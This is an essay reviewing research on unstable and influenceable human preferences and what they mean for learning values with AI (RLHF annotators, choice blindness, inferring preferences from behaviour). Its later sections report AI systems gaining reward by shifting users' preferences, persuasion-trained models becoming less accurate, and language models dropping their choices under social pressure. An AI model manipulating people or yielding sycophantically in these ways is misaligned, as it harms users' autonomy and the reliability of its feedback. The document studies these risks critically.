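But impatience for immediate rewards doesn't explain every reversal. In 2015 the economist Yoram Halevy asked people on different dates to choose between earlier and later payments. At least half chose consistently over time. Of the rest, about half had shown no special preference for immediate payment when choosing on a single date between payments at different delays.

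Where hyperbolic discounting does apply, both preferences can be highly reliable. Every month, the person may plan to wait for the $100 and then take the $60 instead. A system that learns from her plans and one that learns from her last-minute choices would then permanently differ in their estimates of what she prefers, and more data would only make each estimate more certain.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

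Moral judgements might seem steadier than choices about money or snacks. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how stable they are by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision that AI researchers have used to study how machines could learn moral values.

The researchers described fictional patients by features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. They analysed the answers of 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second, which used more complicated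 cases.

In the second study, people chose their usual patient at least 99% of the time in the easy cases but only 86–88% of the time in the controversial ones (90–95% in the first study). If someone chooses her usual patient 86% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one of the repeated pairs.

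Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the instability. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in one case. The best predictor of instability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people changed their answers more often when these weights gave the two patients similar scores. The drift-diffusion model predicts the same pattern, because weak evidence makes choices slower and less consistent. Much of the instability could therefore be random variation around fixed priorities.

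The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80–83% of possible pairs, not much more than the 73–78% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on about 89%, so the small number of answers per session explains only part of the disagreement. However, the simulated person never made random errors, which would have reduced the agreement without any change in priorities.

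*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, repeated the study on a larger scale and looked for lasting change. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. These rates are similar to those in an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their verdict.

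Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Converse had not found this sign of lasting change in his survey. Keswani and colleagues also found that participants whose answers were relatively stable came to rely on fewer features. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. An AI system should probably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but it can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

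The participants with the least stable answers seemed to keep changing how much weight they gave to each feature. The evidence for this is less convincing, because the measure adds up the changes between sessions and so can only increase. Errors in fitting a model to 60 answers would increase it even for someone whose priorities never changed. However, these participants were harder to predict. Preference models trained on each person's answers had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. In three of four tests, the error rate also rose with time since training.

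Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might be more consistent. Two weeks is also too short to show how people's moral views change over years.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the human answers used in RLHF are non-attitudes. They looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored up to four chatbot answers on one screen, using a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

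Ghafouri and his co-authors compared the scores that each person gave to similar items, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. But similar items may deserve different scores. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts or the chatbot's answers differed. The other 65 pairs had identical prompts and answers, and in 44 of them the answers also came from the same language model.

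Ghafouri and colleagues examined these 44 cases closely. In one, a person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as the result of confusion or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on the researchers' own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as evidence for their categories, but their criteria made it almost inevitable. Some of the scores may also have differed because the alternatives did, since a greeting could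 reasonably get 100 beside worse ones and 50 beside better ones.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, compared with 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is surprising given that only 19.9% of the 683 pairs were inconsistent. It is closer to the 54.9% rate in a larger set of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix. In that set, the rate stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. Participants scored several answers to each prompt, so many of these pairs probably contain different answers to the same question. The purpose of the task was to give those answers different scores, so the median is poor evidence that people contradict themselves.

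The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues created their prompts by asking a language model to write 11 versions of each original, from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in substance. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and another what personal details it keeps. From their detailed results, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings appear to have differed in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues expected.

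The three pairs they considered equivalent provide a better test:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But on average, people rated the first prompt 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a real difference between the two requests. The app prompts are stronger evidence of instability, because their average ratings were almost the same and more than a fifth of people still gave them very different ratings.

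### Whether inconsistent annotators change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across a random selection of prompts. They classed people with relatively high variation within themes as inconsistent, without using repeated ratings.

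But someone can have good reasons to rate prompts on the same theme differently. Suppose one annotator considers any question about privacy harmful, while another accepts questions about privacy law but objects to questions about stalking. The second will look less consistent, although she may give exactly the same ratings if asked again. "Inconsistent" annotators may also have given lower harm ratings on average because they judged each request separately instead of treating the whole theme as harmful.

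The researchers then split the annotators at the median and repeatedly sampled five people to simulate a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The reported 18.6% matches only the sum of the two. Average ratings differed by 13.2 points between the halves. The paper describes this as the shift caused by filtering, but removing one half should shift the average by only about half as much. Any change of annotators would probably reverse some verdicts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

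Ghafouri and colleagues report that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that they vary with the content and wording of prompts. General carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation, though an annotator who passes such checks can still have momentary lapses.

Another objection is that developers can handle inconsistency with better statistical models, which allow some annotators or items to be noisier than others. Ghafouri and his co-authors accept that such models would help, but argue that developers should discard non-attitudes, whereas constructed preferences may still contain useful information about what annotators value. They add that the errors lean in one direction, because inconsistent annotators are more permissive. The first argument is persuasive, but the second relies on their doubtful measure of inconsistency.

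Repeating questions would provide better evidence. If 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, repeating 5% of them would add $250. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with other items in between so that they don't answer from memory. Repetition alone would not distinguish an annotator who has no opinion from one who finds the decision close, as many participants in the kidney studies did.

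### Asking again after the consequences

People may also judge advice differently after acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting feedback both when a chatbot gives advice and after its consequences become clearer. Its browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a conversation and then looks for a later email on the same subject. For example, if a user discusses travel plans with a chatbot and later receives a booking confirmation, BITE shows her the conversation again and asks whether she would now rate it differently.

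Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed most clearly, falling in 32 conversations and rising in eight. The evidence is tentative because the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and the researchers also tested several other ratings. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it. A matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. Most of the conversations were about homework, where the consequences may take longer than two days to appear.

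The interviews help explain why later ratings could be useful. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, then learned that it was no longer in force. She lowered her opinion of the answer, but her preference for accurate information had presumably not changed. Her later rating was a better guide to that preference because she now knew the answer was out of date.

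## How choosing and outside influence change preferences

The chatbot user who lowered her rating had only learned a new fact, but other events change what a person wants. Choosing something can make people like it more, and a survey question or a recommendation can push them towards one answer. These changes have a direction, so they don't tend to cancel out over many answers as random variation does. They matter for AI because a system that can change people's preferences can score well by making people easier to satisfy.

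### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes how, in three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants said nothing about 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

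Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the experiment to moral attitudes. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale to fight crime. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper came away from the questionnaire and revealed opposite statements beside the same ratings. The researchers then asked them to explain three answers, two of which had been reversed. Slightly under half of the reversals were corrected, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. People with stronger opinions noticed reversals more often, but 31% went unnoticed even when the rating was at an end of the scale.

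A participant may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, the participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had apparently accepted. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Whether or not they objected, their pupils had also widened when the wrong picture appeared, as pupils do when people are surprised.

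In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, 23 people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at the time. Noticing a swap without saying so therefore seems to explain most of the effect for distinctive pictures but much less of it for faces, which people find hard to remember.

Misleading people about what they chose can also change their later choices. Johansson and colleagues (2014) found that people who had accepted a swapped face as their choice were more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Hall and colleagues (2013) reported that secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such people knowingly changed their minds when they saw the false outcome and later forgot their original choice. If so, they knew more about their choices than the term "choice blindness"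 suggests, but the experimenter still changed their preferences.

### Swapped answers in AI feedback

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to AI training. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and gave written reasons for ten of their choices. For four of those ten, the page that asked for reasons showed the rejected answer as the one the worker had chosen. The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so by this measure 91% went undetected. One worker had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The worker was then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

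Wu treats the result as evidence that RLHF depends on preferences that the annotation process itself shapes. But the swaps happened after the workers had made their choices, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded those choices correctly. Wu argues that workers who notice a swap without objecting "produce the same corrupted training signal", but a swap would corrupt the data only if the system replaced the recorded choice with the swapped one.

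The experiment suggests that workers had weak memories of their choices or little commitment to them. Their written reasons matched the answer they originally chose in 69 of the 200 cases and the substituted answer in 42. In another 71, the reasons were too vague to match either. Nine workers described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any of the swaps. Forgetting may not be the whole explanation, since *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that poor memory alone does not produce the effect. A worker might also remember her choice but not care enough to correct the page.

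An undetected swap could still harm the data if it changed how the worker judged later answers. The experiments with faces suggest it might, but Wu did not test this. The interface also made swaps unusually easy to miss because it showed workers one answer at a time when they explained their choices, whereas professional annotation systems often keep both answers on the screen.

Wu also tested whether AI judges keep better track of their choices. Most could identify their earlier choice but gave it up under slight social pressure. When fifteen language models were calmly told that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. In another test, a user correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, and the median model changed its answer 91% of the time.

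### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Wu then measured each model's reward margin, the average difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing about 33% halved it for a model with 2 billion.

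A smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20 points. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, the share favouring A becomes

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77.2%

A's lead falls by 45%, to ln(0.772 / 0.228), or 1.22 points, but A is still ahead. A reward model should become less confident when its labels become less reliable, so much of this fall may be an appropriate response to noise.

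Accuracy on new pairs is a better measure of the ranking, and it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. Wu considers this dangerous because a developer who monitors accuracy may overlook the damage. In another test, the reward models picked the answer they rated best from up to 64 answers to each prompt. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less their picks improved on random ones. At 50% there was no improvement, which is unsurprising because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer is better.

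The damage depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the small model's preferences changed on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed them on only 23%. This matters because people are more likely to lose track of close decisions, and Grassi and colleagues found that participants objected less often to swaps when they had been less confident in their choice. But reversing every close pair is an extreme test. The crowdworker experiment doesn't show that annotators mislabel 16% or 33% of comparisons, so the 91% figure is weak evidence of whether real training data are near these limits.

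### Arbitrary prices in a consistent order

A person's answers can also follow an orderly pattern yet depend on an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

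The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked how much people would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents demanded more than those who had first considered 10 cents, but both groups wanted more money for longer noises. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that people may have no definite price in mind for an unfamiliar experience, but that once they name one, they adjust later prices sensibly. An economist who saw only one group's answers would find an orderly demand curve and might wrongly infer that each person had started with a price in mind.

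Later experiments suggest that random numbers sometimes influence the prices people give, but rarely by as much as in the original keyboard results. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random numbers had little influence on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis and two colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that chance could explain. A 2021 meta-analysis of such experiments found a moderate average effect.

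Comparisons should be less vulnerable than ratings to this kind of influence. If an annotator's first example leads her to rate every answer 20 points too high, she will still put the answers in the same order. But many questions about AI require an absolute level, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for a benefit. An arbitrary starting point could affect everyone's answers to these questions while leaving each person's answers consistent.

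### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then let them choose between two as a gift. When they rated the appliances again, they usually rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many later studies with the same design found the same pattern. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that such changes contradict a major assumption of economics, that choices reflect preferences without changing them.

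In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this design would produce the pattern even if choosing had no effect on preferences. Suppose a woman's underlying ratings are 6.5 for a toaster and 5.5 for a lamp, but random error leads her to rate both at 6. Asked to choose, she will probably take the toaster, because she likes it more. Her second ratings will, on average, be 6.5 and 5.5. The toaster seems to have gained half a point and the lamp to have lost half a point, but her preferences have stayed the same, and her choice reflected a difference that her first ratings missed.

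Researchers can remove this artefact by adding a second group that gives both ratings before choosing. This group's ratings also move apart in the direction of the later choice, but choosing cannot be the cause. If the ratings move further apart in the group that chooses after the first rating and before the second, the difference is evidence that choosing changed their preferences. A 2021 meta-analysis by Adi Enisman and colleagues covered 43 studies that controlled for the artefact and found that choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations.

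In a 2010 experiment, Tali Sharot and her colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see consciously and asked them to choose one. The screen showed only meaningless symbols, so the choices could not reflect any preference between the destinations. People still gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer chose for them. Choice blindness also avoids the artefact. If someone later prefers a face that she originally rejected, her first choice can't have revealed an existing preference for it.

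The effect is real but modest. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from the later research that it occurs most often when people's initial preferences are weak or uncertain. This could mislead developers who repeat questions to check whether annotators are consistent. An annotator with no preference may pick an answer at random, come to like it slightly more, and pick it again, so her consistency would be partly a result of answering the first time.

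### When an AI system changes its own target

An annotator's choices change her preferences by accident, but an AI system trained to satisfy people could learn to change their preferences systematically, because that may be the easiest way to earn a high reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

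In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward function R<sub>θ</sub> is not fixed but depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. The system's actions can change this state. The model describes how with a transition function,

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that action a will turn the world from s into s′ and the person from θ into θ′.

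In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

| Bob's outlook | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

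Before the system influences him, Bob wants it never to show him such material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but afterwards he wants it always to show him that material. No policy scores best under both sets of preferences, so a developer has to decide which set counts.

### Initial, current and final preferences

Suppose the system has ten steps, and Bob begins with his original outlook. The developer could score every step by Bob's initial preferences, by the preferences he has at the time, or by the ones he ends up with:

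| Standard | Leave him alone throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 100 | −1,000 |
| Current preferences | 100 | 800 |
| Final preferences | 100 | 1,000 |

Judged by his preferences at each step, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 points and each of the next nine scores 100. The system therefore gains by changing his preferences if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to using this standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

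Even if Bob's first score were −1,000 instead of −100, to better reflect how much he hated the prospect, the system would still gain by changing him if it had at least 13 steps. Adding the scores also requires assuming that a point means the same to Bob before and after the change, but utilities are no easier to compare between a person's earlier and later selves than between two travellers.

Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it even more reason to change him. This is true even with a single step, because a converted Bob approves of his own conversion. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it. People often judge better in hindsight, which is the standard's appeal, but if an answer flatters an annotator or hides its mistakes, her judgement afterwards may reward influence she would have objected to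 beforehand.

Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example, but not in others. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will try to convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start of treatment could similarly encourage the unhealthy habits of thought the patient came to change.

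This standard also doesn't always stop the system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. One uses the preferences that a person would have developed without the system, but it also pushes the poet into a life he will hate, and it rules out helping people develop better than they would have by themselves. Another considers only the next step. This protects Bob, since the benefit of converting him comes later, but it rewards clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored training its recommender to account for longer-term effects partly to avoid that problem.

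The most cautious standard allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. These examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows people's preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem.

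### Evidence that AI systems change opinions

Recent experiments show that AI systems can change people's views, whether or not anyone intends this. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a much larger gain than tailoring its arguments to the individual produced. More than a third of the change in people's views remained after a month. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

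Moshe Glickman and Sharot found in 2025 that an AI system can amplify small biases even if it isn't designed to persuade anyone. Participants who judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad chose "sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. When new participants saw this system's judgements, they went from choosing "sad" about 50% of the time to 56%. These were judgements of fact rather than preferences, but a reward model trained on slightly biased annotators' ratings could start a similar feedback loop.

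Recommender systems can also have effects that outlast their use. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. They reported in 2026 that users who switched to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative positions on several political questions. Switching the algorithm off did not move people's opinions back, apparently because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists whose posts they continued to see. Asking such users about their preferences would therefore partly measure the algorithm's influence.

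### Learning and manipulation

A system that never changed anyone's preferences would be useless as a teacher. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape what people want, and many people are glad of it. It is hard to distinguish such influence from what happened to Bob.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores alone can't determine when an AI should influence someone. In their example, Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started. Her scores and the way they change are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the scores must treat them the same way.

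Her later approval can't settle the matter, because Bob also approves once he has changed. Requiring approval in advance would be too strict, since people often come to value a subject only by studying it. A more promising test is how the change comes about. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model. This reduced their belief by about 20% for at least two months. The model mostly gave specific evidence against the theory. This resembles learning, because the participants could check the evidence and would have had reason to ignore it if it was false. Flattery and invented facts, by contrast, work equally well whether or not the conclusion is true.

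Many cases fall between the two. A chatbot can mislead someone with a one-sided selection of accurate facts, and the feed on X showed its users different posts without giving them any argument. Diana's trainer doesn't teach her anything either, so if its nudges are acceptable, it may be because she could easily refuse them. A developer applying any of these distinctions would need to know what the system told the person, whether it was true and how free she was to ignore it, but preference data normally record only which option she chose.

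## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

A person's choice doesn't show why she made it. Suppose a woman on a diet eats cake every afternoon. If she wants to lose weight but gives in to temptation, an assistant that orders her groceries should leave out the cake. If she wants cake more than she wants to lose weight, the assistant should order some. If she wrongly believes that this cake is low in calories, the assistant should tell her that it isn't.

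A person's behaviour depends on what she wants, what she believes and how she decides, but an observer sees only the behaviour. He can't work out all three from that alone, just as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't work out what they are.

### Why observation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can solve this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes her reasoning, habits and biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. Their argument runs as follows:

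1. By watching her, an observer can learn at most her whole policy.
2. For any reward function, some planner turns it into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy.
3. Her policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.
4. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about her reward function or planner that he can't get from watching her.

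The dieter's behaviour fits at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed dieter | Health more than cake | Plans sensibly, but gives in when cake is near |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 point for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the highest score |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 point for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Always takes the action with the lowest score |
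| Creature of habit | Nothing, since every action scores 0 | Follows fixed rules, such as eating cake at four o'clock |

All four predict exactly the same behaviour, including what she says. The maximiser, for example, scores a point for announcing her diet and another for eating the cake. But they imply very different ways to help her. An assistant should bring the maximiser her cake and stop the minimiser from doing whatever she is about to do, while nothing it does matters to the creature of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

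When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the dieter does has 10,000 lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because each has to reproduce her behaviour. The maximiser explanation adds only a few lines to this program, which award a point to whatever action it produces and then pick the action with the most points.

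Even if the shortest program works by weighing health against temptation, the sensible explanation would be only slightly simpler than the absurd ones, which can be made by adding a few lines to that program. For example, a few lines can reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner seek the lowest score. The program then describes a woman who wants to be unhealthy and is bad at it, rather than one who wants to be healthy and is bad at it. Such small differences in length depend on the programming language.

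Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is, and people disagree about this between cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with examples rather than a proof. If it is wrong, the sensible explanation might be slightly shorter than the absurd ones, but an observer's conclusion about what she wants would then depend on which programming language he used to measure length.

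People nevertheless infer each other's desires all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Their argument shows that a developer has to build some assumptions into a system before it can learn from the dieter's behaviour what she wants, but it doesn't show that nobody can know what she wants.

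### Assuming particular errors

A developer can specify in advance which errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that allows for false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random error. In one example, a woman sets out by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch.

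Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 5, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. At first the café is six steps away and the two doughnut shops are three and four steps away. The café is worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the doughnuts 1.25 and 1, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, the café is two steps away and worth 3.3, but the doughnut is worth 5, so she chooses the doughnut.

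The model infers from a route which combinations of values, beliefs and impatience would make that route likely. In one test, a simulated person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A model that allowed only random error inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such routes. After seeing the traveller choose the café twice, the participants considered temptation the most plausible explanation. This shows that the model's assumptions match people's, but not that they are correct. The model avoids the absurd explanations partly because only restaurants have value in it. If the woman could value the walk itself, her route might have been exactly what she wanted.

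The approach can go badly wrong if the developer assumes the wrong kind of error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

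If the developer correctly identifies the error a person makes, however, her mistakes can reveal preferences that rational behaviour would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards she values more. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the one she values more, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which reward she prefers.

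### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases instead. They simulated people moving around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Half of them also had random noise added to their choices. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, then used this to infer what they wanted on new grids.

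The researchers knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that the network could not do this without assumptions. They assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on every grid. One version of the method also knew the true rewards on some grids, while another started from the assumption that people were nearly rational. To score each method, they planned a route using the rewards it had inferred and calculated what share of the maximum true reward the route would earn:

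| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learn the biases without either assumption | 3% |

Removing the assumption of near-rationality therefore made the method almost useless, much as the theoretical argument predicts. The successful versions also lost some reward because they used neural networks, which only approximate how people plan. When a simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact calculation achieved 98% of the maximum reward, while the networks achieved about 87%.

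The exact calculation also did well under the false assumption that biased people were rational. When their choices contained no random noise, it achieved between 88% and 99%, probably because most of them eventually reached the best square. But it achieved only 9% for a person who planned correctly and chose noisily, so on these simple grids, treating random choices as intentional did more harm than ignoring bias.

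Shah and colleagues conclude that developers need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases. They tested only simulated people, and acknowledge that a real person probably has different biases in different tasks. The version with known rewards also requires cases where someone already knows what the person wants. This is easy to know when a chess player is trying to win, but harder when the dieter is deciding what to eat.

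### Evidence from theory, speech and the brain

Resource rationality could narrow the possible explanations, because it assumes that people make good use of limited time and memory. This rules out the perfect minimiser, since someone who used her mind well wouldn't choose the worst action every time, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that a woman simply wants cake. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the approach extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it explains biases as good strategies for the environments where humans evolved, which assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

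A more obvious solution is to ask the dieter. If she says she regrets eating the cake, most people would take this as evidence that she was weak-willed. But her words are part of her policy, so they fit all four explanations unless the observer assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. This is usually much safer than assuming perfect rationality, but it can fail. People's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions, and some people change their minds about which choices are rational when they hear an argument.

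Looking inside someone's mind could provide further evidence of their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may have calculated from her cards that she will probably win, which suggests that she wants money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, which suggests that she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the algorithm in her head could tell which motive she had.

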